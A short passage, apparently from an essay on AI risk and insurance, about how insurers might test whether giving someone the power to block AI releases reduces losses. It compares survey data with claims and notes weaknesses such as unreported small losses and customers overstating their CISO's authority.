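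A group willing to run such an experiment is probably better managed than most, so the results might not apply everywhere. Insurers could gather broader evidence by asking thousands of customers each year who in their organisation can block an AI release, then comparing the answers with later claims. Claims are a more reliable measure than confidence because someone has to document a loss. But they leave out losses below the deductible, and customers who want a cheaper policy have a reason to exaggerate their CISO's authority.
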